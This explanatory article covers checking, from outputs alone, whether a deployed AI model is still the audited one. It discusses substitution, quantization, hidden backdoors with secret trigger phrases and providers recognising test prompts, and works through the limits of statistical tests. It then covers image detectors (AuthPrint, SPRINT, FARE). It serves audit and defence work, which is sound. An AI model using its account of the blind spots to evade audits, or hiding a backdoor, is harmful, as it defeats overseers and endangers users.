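# Checking from its outputs whether a deployed AI model is still the one that was audited

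## Why an audited model has to be checked again after deployment

In an AI audit, an outside party tests a model, for example for biased decisions or dangerous capabilities, and reports or certifies the result. Most people then use the model through an online service. They send prompts to an application programming interface (API) and receive answers, but they can't see the system that produces them. The provider, the company that runs the service, can change that system at any time. Anyone who relies on the audit therefore needs a way to tell whether the deployed model is still the one the auditor examined, and often the only evidence available is the model's answers.

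Checking that a deployed model is still the one that was audited matters more as audits become more common. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year (Facchini, *Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026). In December 2026, the White House announced that AI companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and introduces a deployment check at the second level, where auditors verify that the model they examine is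 also the one in service.

### Certification and verification

*AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), a study of image generators, divides the process into two phases. In the certification phase, the provider gives the auditor access to a model, and the auditor sends it many prompts and collects the outputs as a reference sample for later comparison. The auditor may also train a detector on these outputs. The verification phase begins once the service is open to users. The verifier, who may be the auditor, a regulator or a customer with access to the auditor's detector, receives only outputs and has to decide whether they are consistent with those the auditor collected.

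An auditor certifies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, together with the settings and processing used to run them. In a later paper, *FARE* (2026), Yao and Juarez treat the certified object as the weights and the pipeline around them, such as the number of processing steps and any editing of the finished image. For services that write computer code, *CertClaim* (2026) lists the weights, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the provider's hidden instructions and the numerical format among the things the provider controls. Here, a generator means the weights together with these settings and processing. The certified model is the generator that the auditor examined, and the deployed model is the one that answers users afterwards.

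Yao and Juarez assume in both papers that the provider behaves honestly during certification and answers every query with one fixed model. If a provider had already mixed a cheaper model into its answers during certification, the reference sample would include that model's outputs, and a later switch to it could go unnoticed.

Facchini's own experiment shows how far a service can drift from its audit in a year. In September 2025, Facchini had language models from four providers decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. A year later, two of the four models had been withdrawn and a third was no longer available through the access route used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original dated name. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts, byte for byte. The advantage for founders from elite universities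 had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Across all nine measured effects taken together, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 200 repetitions. None of the nine effects passed the strictest test by itself, so the evidence is for a shift in the overall pattern. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed the way it ran.

Facchini read the terms and documentation of six firms and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. The notice periods in the firms' documentation ranged from none to six months. In the two cases that could be checked, the provider gave three months' notice although its policy promised six.

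### What can change in between

A deviation is any difference between the output distributions of the certified and deployed generators, meaning the probabilities they assign to each possible output for a prompt. Causes range from deliberate cost-cutting to mistakes.

| Change | What happens | Does it save the provider money? |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | A smaller, older or unrelated model answers under the certified model's name (substitution) | Usually, and this is the main motive |
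| Quantization | The provider stores the weights at lower numerical precision | Yes: less memory and computing |
| Fewer sampling steps | An image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step takes fewer steps | Yes: less computing per image |
| Fine-tuning | The provider trains the model further, for instance to block a newly found misuse | Not as a rule; the aim is different behaviour |
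| New system prompt | The hidden instructions that precede the user's prompt change | Seldom; the change may be a decision or a mistake |
| Infrastructure fault | Requests reach the wrong server, or a software bug distorts the model's probabilities | No; this is an accident |

A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that charges for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but runs the 70-billion version. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies partial substitution, in which a cheaper model answers only a random share of requests, and points out that even a small share saves money while leaving most responses unchanged. In *AuthPrint*, Yao and Juarez use the economic motive to limit the adversary, excluding any form of cheating that would cost more than running the certified model.

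Other deliberate changes have little to do with saving money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) observe in *Model Equality Testing* that providers may watermark their outputs to recognise the text later, or fine-tune a model to add functions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that an insider or a compromised supplier could also sabotage a model by inserting a backdoor.

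Accidental changes can be just as hard to detect from outside. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a routing error sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers in its worst hour, and that the company's own evaluations missed the resulting loss of quality. A deployed system can also deviate from the audited one without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes changes that included a lower default for reasoning effort and a new line in the system prompt, which affected the coding product but not the API.

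### Integrity, quality and safety

A deployed model has integrity if it is the same one the auditor certified, whether or not it is safe. A provider that fine-tunes its model to refuse dangerous requests may make it safer, but the model then fails an integrity check. A model that was already harmful when the auditor approved it passes if the provider leaves it unchanged.

An audit of one model does not describe its replacement, even if the replacement is better. In September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) announced that all requests for its V4 Pro model would soon go to the newer V4.1 Flash, citing tests in which Flash performed better and cost less. It kept V4 Pro available after users asked for it, but its change log states that requests for the retired V4 Flash go to V4.1 Flash. When Facchini compared an earlier DeepSeek model with its successor, the advantage for elite founders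 had largely shifted from the amounts they were paid to their chance of getting any money: the gap between elite and other founders in that chance rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts paid to those who got some fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor relying on the old result would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts.

An output test can therefore support the claim that something changed. Yao and Juarez state in *FARE* that their detector does not infer whether a deviation is benign or malicious, and either kind could produce the same change in the output. Somebody also has to decide which differences matter. The auditor and the provider can agree on a set of permitted configurations, meaning the ways of serving the certified model that count as honest. A similar decision arises in law about when a modified system needs a new assessment. *FARE*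 uses the strictest rule, permitting exactly one configuration.

### Testing for a change: the number-picking example

Language models usually choose each word by a random draw, so two identical models will often answer the same prompt differently. Comparing one answer from each therefore can't show whether the models are the same. The verifier has to compare their output distributions, which it can only estimate by collecting many answers.

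In an invented example, the certified model answers 7 in 40% of cases when asked to "pick a number from 1 to 10", and the deployed model does so in 30%. The verifier doesn't know these rates and has only a sample of answers from each model. The verifier starts by assuming that both samples come from the same distribution. This assumption is called the null hypothesis, and Gao and colleagues use it to compare a service with a reference. The verifier then measures the difference between the samples and calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, commonly 5%, the verifier rejects the null hypothesis and flags the deployment.

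The verifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag a deployment that has not changed, and the rate at which it does so is the false-alarm rate, set by the 5% limit. It can also miss a real deviation. The share of real deviations that the test flags is its detection rate, or statistical power, and a common target is 80%. Facchini used both figures, 5% and 80%, to plan the size of the investment audit.

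How many answers does the verifier need to meet both targets? Let *n* be the number from each model. The share of 7s in a sample scatters around the true share *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and because the two samples are independent, the variances add up. The difference between the two shares therefore has the standard error

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6+0.3\times0.7}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}.$$

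With a few hundred answers this difference follows a bell curve closely. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, rest their analysis of answer frequencies on the same approximation. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.96 standard errors from the centre, so the verifier raises the alarm beyond that distance from zero. For 80% of trials to land beyond the alarm line, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors past it. The true difference is 0.10, which gives

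$$0.10=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}},\qquad n=\frac{2.80^2\times0.45}{0.10^2}\approx353.$$

So the verifier needs about 350 answers from each model, and raises the alarm when the shares of 7s differ by more than roughly seven percentage points. (A slightly more exact version, which calculates the alarm line as if both models had the same share, gives 356.)

The number of answers needed depends mostly on the size of the change, which is squared in the denominator. If the deployed model had answered 7 in 35% of cases instead of 30%, halving the difference, the verifier would need about 1,470 answers from each model. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% has a smaller effect, raising the original figure to about 525. With only 100 answers from each model, the test would miss the drop from 40% to 30% about two times in three, so finding no difference in such a small test is weak evidence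 that nothing changed. Facchini makes the same point about the investment audit, where failure to detect a difference counts as missing evidence unless a separate test has ruled out a change of a given size.

### One output or many, a reference or the past

A single answer to the number question gives almost no evidence of which model produced it. A verifier who flagged every answer other than 7 would flag the deployed model 70% of the time and the certified model 60% of the time. A single image can give more evidence because it consists of many thousands of pixel values, which can carry faint traces of the generator that made it. Yao and Juarez designed *FARE* to give verdicts on single images, both because some users need to trust one particular output and because a provider could mix images from the certified model into a batch to dilute the signal.

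The false-alarm rate means different things for batches and single outputs. For a batch, it is the chance of wrongly flagging an honest endpoint (one address at which one provider serves one named model). For single outputs, it is the share of genuine outputs that the detector rejects. If a service delivered a million genuine images a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 rejections a day.

A batch verdict applies to the service as a whole during the sampling period and does not identify which outputs came from another model. Substitution is also harder to detect when the provider sends only some requests to the other model. If the provider in the number example sent only one request in five there, the share of 7s would fall from 40% to 38%, and the verifier would need about 9,300 answers from each side to reach the same detection rate. For this reason, *API-TAIL* treats a small share of substituted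 answers as the hard case.

The verifier also has to choose a trusted reference to compare the outputs with. This can be the sample from the certification phase. If the developer has published the model's weights, the verifier can run the model independently. For a closed model, *CertClaim* uses the developer's own endpoint as the standard for anyone else who claims to serve it. With a larger reference sample, later checks need fewer answers. If the auditor collected so many answers at certification that the 40% figure was practically exact, about 180 fresh answers from the deployed model would be enough, instead of 350.

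Without such a reference, the verifier can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, as Facchini did with GPT-4.1. Chauvin and colleagues do this with log-probability tracking, which records the probabilities that some services return along with the text. This method needs no help from the provider and can run every hour, but its baseline is whatever model the service was running when monitoring began. If the provider swapped the model in the week after certification and a customer began monitoring a month later, the customer's record could show no change even though every entry came from the wrong model.

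## What a statistical test on outputs can and cannot guarantee

A verifier can compare a service's outputs with a reference sample or with the service's own earlier outputs. In both cases, the test either rejects the null hypothesis or passes the service. The theory behind both results assumes honest sampling, meaning that the provider answers the verifier just as it answers everyone else. A provider that recognises test prompts could break this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, both results are weaker than they may sound.

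### What a rejection and a pass mean

Gao and colleagues define the null hypothesis for a fixed prompt distribution, meaning a set of prompts and how often the verifier sends each one. A rejection is evidence that the generator has changed, because an unchanged generator would give the same output distribution on every prompt. The rejection doesn't show how the outputs differ on prompts outside the set.

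A test sometimes rejects a model that hasn't changed, and the chance of at least one such false alarm grows as the test is repeated. A verifier that tests an unchanged service every month with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. To keep the yearly chance near 5%, the verifier has to lower the rate for each monthly test to about 0.4%.

*CertClaim* proves that a test for exact equality can reject a provider that serves the right model in a permitted configuration. If that configuration's outputs differ at all from the reference, and the test can detect the difference, the probability of rejection approaches one as the number of answers grows. A rejection from a large sample may therefore reflect a difference too small to matter.

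A pass means that the test found no difference of the kind and size it can detect. Suppose the verifier in the number-picking example collects 353 answers from each model and both samples contain 40% 7s. The standard error of the difference is then 3.7 percentage points, so a pass shows only that the rate of 7s has probably not changed by more than about seven points in either direction. It does not show whether any other property of the answers has changed.

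### A limit that applies to every test

Statisticians usually measure how far apart two distributions are by the total variation distance. An event is any yes-or-no property of an output, such as "the answer is 7" or "the answer explains how to make a weapon". For each event, one takes the difference between the probabilities that the two models give it. The total variation distance *d* is the largest such difference over all possible events, and Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, shows that it also equals half the sum of the differences over single outputs:

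$$d(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_{y}|P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

If 7 makes up 30% of the deployed model's answers instead of 40%, and none of the other nine numbers becomes less common, the distance is 0.10.

For any test on a single answer, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most this distance, *d*. Flagging every answer other than 7 reaches this limit, with a false-alarm rate of 60% and a detection rate of 70%.

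If the total variation distance between two models' distributions over a single answer is *d*, the distance between their distributions over *n* independent answers is at most *n* times *d*. When *d* is 0.0001, a test on 200 answers with a 5% false alarm rate detects the change at most 5% + 200 × 0.01% = 7% of the time, whatever the test computes. The changed model would pass at least 93% of the time, compared with 95% for an unchanged one.

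### How far the audit's findings carry over

"The output is harmful" is also an event, so the total variation distance limits how much the rate of harmful outputs can change. If *h* is the share of harmful outputs on a fixed prompt distribution, then

$$h_{\text{deployed}}\le h_{\text{certified}}+d.$$

If the auditor found harmful outputs at a rate of 0.1%, and the distance between the audited and deployed models' output distributions is at most 2%, the deployed rate is at most 2.1%. This guarantee is weak because it allows a 21-fold increase. For rare harms, the bound is useful only if the distance is about as small as the audited rate.

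*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) derives the same inequality for any yes-or-no evaluation rule, where an auditor tests a model on generated data and wants to draw conclusions about real data. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) uses a similar bound for harm scores between 0 and 1, so the argument also covers graded harms. Both works need a separate justification for the bound on the distance, and the protocols in the first paper do not provide one.

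The audited rate is uncertain too. If the 0.1% came from 10 harmful outputs in 10,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17%. The guarantee in *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* also requires fresh test data, independent of how the developer chose the model. If a provider tries several versions on the same prompts and reports the best one, the reported rate will tend to be too low.

The bound still holds after any later processing because, as Canonne notes, processing two sets of outputs in the same way can't increase the distance between them. If an application translates or summarises the model's answers before users see them, a 2% bound on the raw answers also applies to what users read, as long as the application hasn't changed.

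The bound is much weaker for findings about one kind of prompt. Because both models receive the same prompts, the overall distance is the average of their distances on each prompt. An average of 2% could mean a slight change everywhere or a complete change on one prompt in fifty. If questions about explosives make up 1% of traffic, the deployed model could answer every one of them harmfully and still meet a 2% bound, even if the certified model refused them all. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* gives the same warning about claims that depend on a rare condition.

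### How many answers it takes to show that a distance is small

To use the carry-over bound, the verifier needs evidence that the distance is small. A test supplies that evidence only if it would probably have detected any distribution further away, including ones that nobody anticipated. Meeting that requirement is much harder than detecting one particular change, such as a drop in the share of 7s.

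*A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) gives the standard results for distributions over *k* possible outcomes, for tests that err at most one time in three. For a text, *k* is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, both counted in tokens (the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text). Gao and colleagues give 128,256 tokens as the vocabulary of Llama 3 and 250 tokens as a common length for long answers, so *k* is about 10<sup>1277</sup> for each prompt. The table applies the formulas with ε = 0.1. They omit constant factors, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

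| What the verifier wants to know | Answers needed | 1 token | 2 tokens | 250 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the deployed distribution equal to a fully known one, or more than ε away? | √*k* / ε² | 36,000 | 13 million | 3 × 10<sup>640</sup> |
| The same, with only samples from both models | the larger of *k*<sup>2/3</sup> / ε<sup>4/3</sup> and √*k* / ε² | 55,000 | 140 million | 5 × 10<sup>852</sup> |
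| How large is the distance, to within ε? | *k* / (ε² log *k*) | 760,000 | 48 billion | 2 × 10<sup>1275</sup> |

The square root in the first row comes from the need to see repeated outputs. Suppose the certified model writes each of *k* texts with equal probability, while the deployed model writes only half of them and the verifier doesn't know which half. The distance between the models is 0.5, which is large. But until a text repeats, the verifier has only a list of different texts, which either model could have produced. Repeats become likely only after about √*k* answers, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

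These are worst-case figures, and real language is more predictable. Gao and colleagues expect only a few tokens to be likely at each position. Canonne's survey also covers Valiant and Valiant's result, where the sample size depends on the reference distribution itself and can be small when a few outputs have nearly all the probability. For a question with ten possible answers, the first formula gives about 320 samples, similar to the 350 in the number example. Long texts would still require far too many samples to test. A text with just two equally likely tokens at each of 250 positions has about 10<sup>75</sup> versions, for which the first formula gives about 4 × 10<sup>39</sup> samples.

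The first two rows also concern exact equality, which is stricter than the audit bound requires. If the deployed model is close to the certified one but not identical, a test designed for those two rows may accept or reject it, and the theory makes no promise either way. A verifier would rather have a tolerant test, for example one that accepts distances below 1% and rejects those above 10%. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, calculated the cost of this slack. If the test must accept distances up to ε₁ and reject those above ε₂, the cost depends on the ratio ρ = ε₁/ε₂². The test needs roughly

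$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{k}{\log k}\,\max(\rho,\rho^2)$$

answers when it knows the reference distribution, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With 1% and 10%, ρ is 1. For two-token answers, the second term then comes to about 480 million, compared with 13 million for the first. Only a slack of about 1/√*k* or less comes free, and for 250 tokens that is practically zero.

This obstacle applies to verifiers that see only sampled text. If a verifier could also look up the probability that each model gives to any text, it could draw texts *y* from the certified model *P* and average a simple quantity:

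$$d(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right].$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so about 4,600 texts, whatever their length, are enough to estimate the distance to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) describes earlier work that estimates the distance with this combination of sampling and probability queries. But the provider would have to truthfully report the probability its deployed model gives to texts that the verifier submits.

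### What practical tests compare instead

Tests that work with a few hundred answers reduce each answer to a simpler summary and compare the summaries. The verifier might record only whether each answer solves the task, which word comes first, or which tokens appear at which positions. Summarizing cannot increase the distance between the two models' output distributions (the data processing inequality), but it can reduce that distance to zero even when the models differ.

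Suppose one model writes "take aspirin" half the time and "avoid bleach" the other half, while another writes "avoid aspirin" and "take bleach" equally often. In both models, the first word is equally likely to be "take" or "avoid", and the second is equally likely to be "aspirin" or "bleach". A test that compares word frequencies position by position therefore gives a distance of zero, although the two models never write the same sentence and their total variation distance is 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the string-based distance they use in practice, which also compares texts position by position, can miss this kind of difference.

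*CertClaim* proves that if a test uses only some statistic of the outputs, and a substitute produces the same distribution of that statistic as a permitted configuration, the test flags the substitute no more often than its false-alarm rate, however much data is collected. Passing a test of task accuracy therefore supports a claim about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether, for example, the model has become more willing to help with an attack.

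Weaker distances are still useful for detecting changes. A real substitution usually alters many features at once, and a verifier can choose a feature or prompt that is especially sensitive to changes. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. But a small distance on the chosen feature can't replace *d* in the bound on harmful outputs.

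### When only some requests go to another model

Partial substitution is one case in which the total variation distance has a simple upper limit. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, model such a service as a mixture. If a random share *r* of requests goes to a substitute *R* and the rest to the certified model *P*, the output distribution is

$$Q=(1-r)P+rR,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d(P,Q)=r\,d(P,R)\le r.$$

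If 2% of answers are substituted, the distance is at most 2%, and the harmful rate in the earlier example stays below 2.1% even if every substituted answer is harmful. If only 5% of the substituted answers are harmful, the overall rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. But the verifier needs to know *r* to use these limits, and the same inequality that limits the harm also makes a small share hard to detect. When a provider diverts 1% of requests, 13% of 200-request audits contain no substituted answers, so no analysis of the answers in those audits could reveal the substitution.

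How quickly the cost of detection rises depends on how distinctive the substitute is. Zhang and colleagues call an answer a "tell" if the certified model would rarely give it. If a share *q* of the substitute's answers are tells, the chance of seeing at least one in *m* queries is at least

$$1-(1-rq)^m.$$

If a substitute model answers 5% of queries and 80% of its answers contain a tell, 40 queries give an 80% chance of seeing one. Halving the substituted share doubles the number of queries to 80. For the 40-query test to have a 5% false-alarm rate, the certified model must produce such answers no more than about once in 800 queries. If the substitute gives the same answers as the certified model in only slightly different proportions, the number of queries needed grows with 1/*r*² instead, where *r* is the substituted share. In the number example, diverting one request in five instead of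 all of them raised the sample from about 350 to 9,300.

Zhang and colleagues asked commercial models for random digits and found that, for many pairs of models, the number of queries needed to detect a substitution scaled roughly as 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of responses that come from the substitute model. In the median case, about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries separated honest from mixed services well when that share was 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, respectively. These figures are for a measure that ranks services by how suspicious they look, without setting a false-alarm rate. The audit they deployed fixes that rate in advance, and the number of queries it needs scales as 1/*r*².

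*API-TAIL* gives detection rates for a test with a fixed threshold, using 200 requests and answers of at most 30 tokens. When an older release of the claimed Qwen model answered 5% of requests, the test flagged 9% of audits, and at 25% it flagged 73%. When a DeepSeek model answered 5% of requests instead, the test flagged 76% of audits. A pass after 200 requests is therefore fairly good evidence against an unrelated model answering a small share of requests, but only weak evidence against a closely related one doing so.

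### Rare behaviour and rare prompts

Suppose the deployed model does something dangerous once in 1,000 outputs that the certified model never does. The chance that 200 queries miss it entirely is

$$0.999^{200}\approx0.82.$$

If a model shows a harmful behaviour in 0.1% of its answers, the verifier needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the certified model already shows the behaviour at that rate, one sighting doesn't show that the model has changed, and the verifier has to compare rates. By the formula from the number example, detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 answers from each model. Tests with a few hundred queries therefore can't check rare harms directly, but they can detect a substitution that also changes ordinary answers, and the verifier then knows that the old audit no longer applies.

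That indirect route fails if the change affects only rare prompts. An insider could add a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase. If the model is otherwise unchanged and none of the verifier's prompts contain the phrase, its output distribution on those prompts is the same as the audited model's. The test then flags the service exactly as often as it would flag an unchanged one, whether it uses 200 answers or 200 million. Sampling prompts from real traffic hardly helps. If the phrase occurs in one request in 100,000, a sample of 200 has a 0.2% chance of including it. At that frequency, the backdoor can raise the overall rate of harmful answers by at most 0.001 percentage points, yet someone who knows the phrase may get a harmful answer every time.

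The verifier can test rare prompts separately if the auditor can name them. Suppose questions about explosives make up 1% of traffic, and the share of them that get harmful answers rises from 1% to 5%. The verifier can detect the rise, with the usual error rates, from about 280 answers to such questions from each model. If it sampled from general traffic, it would need about 28,000 answers from each model to collect as many relevant ones. Separate tests bring back the problem of repeated false alarms. With 20 groups of prompts and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The verifier therefore has to use a stricter limit for each group, which requires more answers. Output tests offer no guarantee for triggers that the auditor can't guess.

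### What a flag on a single output is worth

Detectors that judge outputs one at a time, as some image detectors do, raise a different problem. Suppose a provider substitutes 1% of outputs, and the detector flags 93% of substitutes and 1% of genuine outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, 100 are substitutes and 9,900 are genuine. The detector flags 93 of the substitutes and 99 of the genuine outputs, so the share of flagged outputs that really are substitutes is

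$$\frac{93}{93+99}\approx48\%.$$

A flagged output is therefore slightly more likely than not to be genuine. This probability depends on how common substitution is as well as on the detector's error rates. If the provider substitutes 10% of outputs, 91% of flags are correct, but if it substitutes 0.1%, fewer than 9% are. The same arithmetic applies to tests such as *API-TAIL* that check a whole service, except that the base rate is then the share of tested services that are dishonest.

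Pooling many outputs can give a reliable verdict on the service even when the verdict on each output is unreliable. An honest provider's outputs would trigger the detector 1% of the time, while those of the provider in the example trigger it 1.92% of the time. If the verifier knows the 1% figure precisely from certification, about 1,100 outputs are enough to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of calculation to estimate how much traffic a provider has diverted. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of outputs flagged, then divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. In the example, this gives (1.92 − 1) / (93 − 1), or 1%, which is the true share. The estimate requires a known detection rate for the substitute model. If the verifier doesn't know which model the provider used,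 it can assume a detection rate of 100% and obtain a minimum share, in this case 0.93%.

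## Experiments on image generators

Yao and Juarez built two detectors for image generators, AuthPrint in 2025 and FARE (Forensic Acceptance Region Estimation) in 2026. Both are trained only on images from the certified model and score later images one at a time. Each detector reduces an image to a single score, though even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A pass shows only that the image's score lies within the certified model's usual range, which is much weaker than showing that the output distribution is unchanged.

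### How AuthPrint works

A generator learns from its training pictures how the brightness at one point relates to the brightness elsewhere. Another generator, even one with the same design, learns slightly different relationships, and AuthPrint tries to detect the difference.

During certification, the verifier picks a few positions in the image at random, for example 32, and keeps them secret. It then trains a neural network, the reconstructor, on images from the certified model. The reconstructor receives a complete image and has to predict the brightness values at the secret positions. It can't easily copy these values from the image because it condenses the image into a short summary before predicting them. To predict well, it has to learn regularities in the certified model's images.

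After deployment, a user submits an image to the verifier. The verifier runs the reconstructor and compares its predictions *r* with the actual values *f* at the *l* secret positions:

$$e=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}(r_i-f_i)^2.$$

If the error *e* is below a threshold, the image passes. In an invented example with three secret positions, the actual brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.20, 0.55 and 0.80. For an image from the certified model, the reconstructor might predict 0.22, 0.50 and 0.79, an error of 0.001. For an image from another model, it might predict 0.35, 0.40 and 0.95, an error of 0.0225. With a threshold of 0.01, which Yao and Juarez use as a typical value, the first image passes and the second fails. The user is told whether the image passed, but not the error or the positions.

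### Opposite labels for the same errors

The AuthPrint and FARE papers both use the terms "true positive rate" (TPR) and "false positive rate" (FPR), but a "positive" is an image from the certified model in the AuthPrint paper and an image from any other generator in the FARE paper.

| Figure in the paper | Meaning in the terms used here |
|---|---|
| AuthPrint: FPR at 95% TPR | The miss rate, meaning the share of a substitute's images that pass, when the false-alarm rate is 5% |
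| FARE: TPR at 1% FPR | The detection rate when the false-alarm rate is 1% |

AuthPrint reports miss rates, where lower is better, while FARE reports detection rates. AuthPrint's results also allow a false-alarm rate (the share of genuine images the verifier rejects) five times as high as FARE's main results do. A 5% miss rate for AuthPrint is therefore a weaker result than a 95% detection rate for FARE.

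### AuthPrint's results

The first experiments used StyleGAN2, a generator from Nvidia that produces pictures of one kind of subject and takes no prompt. The certified version was trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. Yao and Juarez tested whether AuthPrint could distinguish it from four substitutes with the same architecture. Two were trained on fewer photographs (1,000 and 30,000). The other two were trained on all 70,000, one with a different technique for varying the photographs during training and one with no such technique. With 32 secret positions and a 5% false-alarm rate, AuthPrint missed none of the substitutes' images. The last two substitutes made this a demanding test because they differed from the certified model only in how the photographs were varied during training.

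Substitutions were harder to detect with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text prompts, than with StyleGAN2. The certified model was version 2.1 and the substitutes were versions 1.1 to 1.5. In most of these experiments every image came from the same prompt, a long description of a neon-lit Japanese café at night. Results depended heavily on how much computing power the verifier could use. A reconstructor with 32 million parameters, the size that had worked for StyleGAN2, failed to reject the substitutes. One with 674 million parameters rejected nearly all images from version 1.1, the oldest. It also helped to use more training images, or to combine several reconstructors with different secret positions and judge each image by the largest of their errors.

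Training the largest reconstructor took about 240 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, and the auditor has to repeat the work for every model it certifies. Even so, the reconstructor was trained on only 512,000 images, compared with 96 million in the StyleGAN2 experiments, because Stable Diffusion takes about 50 times as long to generate an image. Yao and Juarez expect that more data would close much of the gap. They also suspect that Stable Diffusion's many sampling steps may smooth away some of the traces that the detector relies on, a problem that more data may not fix. When they had the model take fewer steps, AuthPrint missed fewer substitutes.

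AuthPrint's weakest result on StyleGAN2 was for quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Yao and Juarez compared the miss rate with a standard score for image quality, on which lower is better. Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, raised the score modestly, to 14.7, when it removed 62.5% of the weights, and AuthPrint caught nearly all of the resulting images. Six-bit quantization raised the score much more, to about 53, yet the miss rate stayed high. AuthPrint caught every image only at four bits, where the score rose above 200. The size of the prediction error therefore doesn't show how much worse the images have become. A provider could badly degrade its images and still pass, while a nearly harmless change could be flagged.

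### The effect of prompts

The choice of prompts changed AuthPrint's results on Stable Diffusion more than anything else. Yao and Juarez compared five sets of prompts, from varied to specific.

| Prompts | Share of substitutes' images that pass, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection | Over 80% |
| Varied prompts about people | Under 65% |
| Six simple prompts such as "a man" or "a child" | About 10% |
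| "A high quality photo" | Slightly more than with the café prompt overall |
| The Japanese café | Under 5% |

With varied prompts, AuthPrint did little better than a detector that rejects 5% of images at random, which would let through 95% of the substitutes' images. Varied prompts produce landscapes, portraits and diagrams, and these subjects differ from one another much more than two versions of Stable Diffusion do. When every picture shows the same café, the remaining variation depends much more on the model.

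An auditor who sends its own requests can use the café prompt, but that doesn't help a customer who wants to check a picture made for some other purpose. Yao and Juarez argue that many real uses, such as profile portraits and product photos, rely on repeated prompts, and that AuthPrint could work there. A provider that recognised the prompt could still send it to the certified model.

### From AuthPrint to SPRINT

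In 2026 Yao and Juarez revised AuthPrint under the name SPRINT, which still relies on secret positions and prediction errors. AuthPrint's verifier draws the positions at random and has to store them, whereas SPRINT's verifier can recalculate them when needed from a master key and the certified model's name. Each certified model gets its own positions and its own reconstructor. The reconstructor has several output branches, each of which predicts different positions. With 32 positions and four branches, each branch predicts eight.

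One task in the SPRINT experiments is to identify which of several known models made an image. The other is AuthPrint's original task of accepting or rejecting an image without a list of possible substitutes. Yao and Juarez treat a pass as evidence that the image is consistent with the certified model, not as general proof of authenticity. They report that the value of a verdict depends on how common substitutes are, and that the method offers limited protection if the key leaks.

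### How FARE works

FARE, which has no secret positions, looks for the faint, noise-like traces that a generator leaves all over its pictures. Most of its design serves to separate these traces from what the pictures show.

FARE first cuts the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 64 patches for a small image and 256 for one of 512 by 512 pixels. A filter then removes most of the content from each patch. For every pixel *x*<sub>0</sub>, it predicts the brightness from the surrounding pixels *x<sub>j</sub>* and keeps only the error, or residual:

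$$\text{residual}=\sum_j w_jx_j-x_0,\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_j w_j=1.$$

In an evenly blue sky, the surrounding pixels predict the central one exactly, so the residual is zero. If the central pixel is slightly brighter, the residual is that small difference. Training sets the weights *w<sub>j</sub>*, but they must add up to 1, so the filter can't revert to passing on plain brightness.

A neural network then scores how suspicious each patch looks, and the image's score is the average of its ten highest patch scores. Averaging over all patches could hide traces that appear in only a few places, while the single highest score might be an accident.

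The difficulty lies in training. The verifier has no images from substitutes, because it can't know which model the provider will switch to. A network that sees only genuine patches can learn to call everything genuine. Yao and Juarez therefore make counterexamples out of the certified images themselves, in two ways:

- They search for a tiny alteration that makes a patch look as genuine as possible to the network, and then train the network to reject the altered patch. The alteration has a minimum size, so the altered patch is never identical to the original.
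- They blur certified images, add noise, compress them as JPEG files, or crop and enlarge them, and train the network to reject the results.

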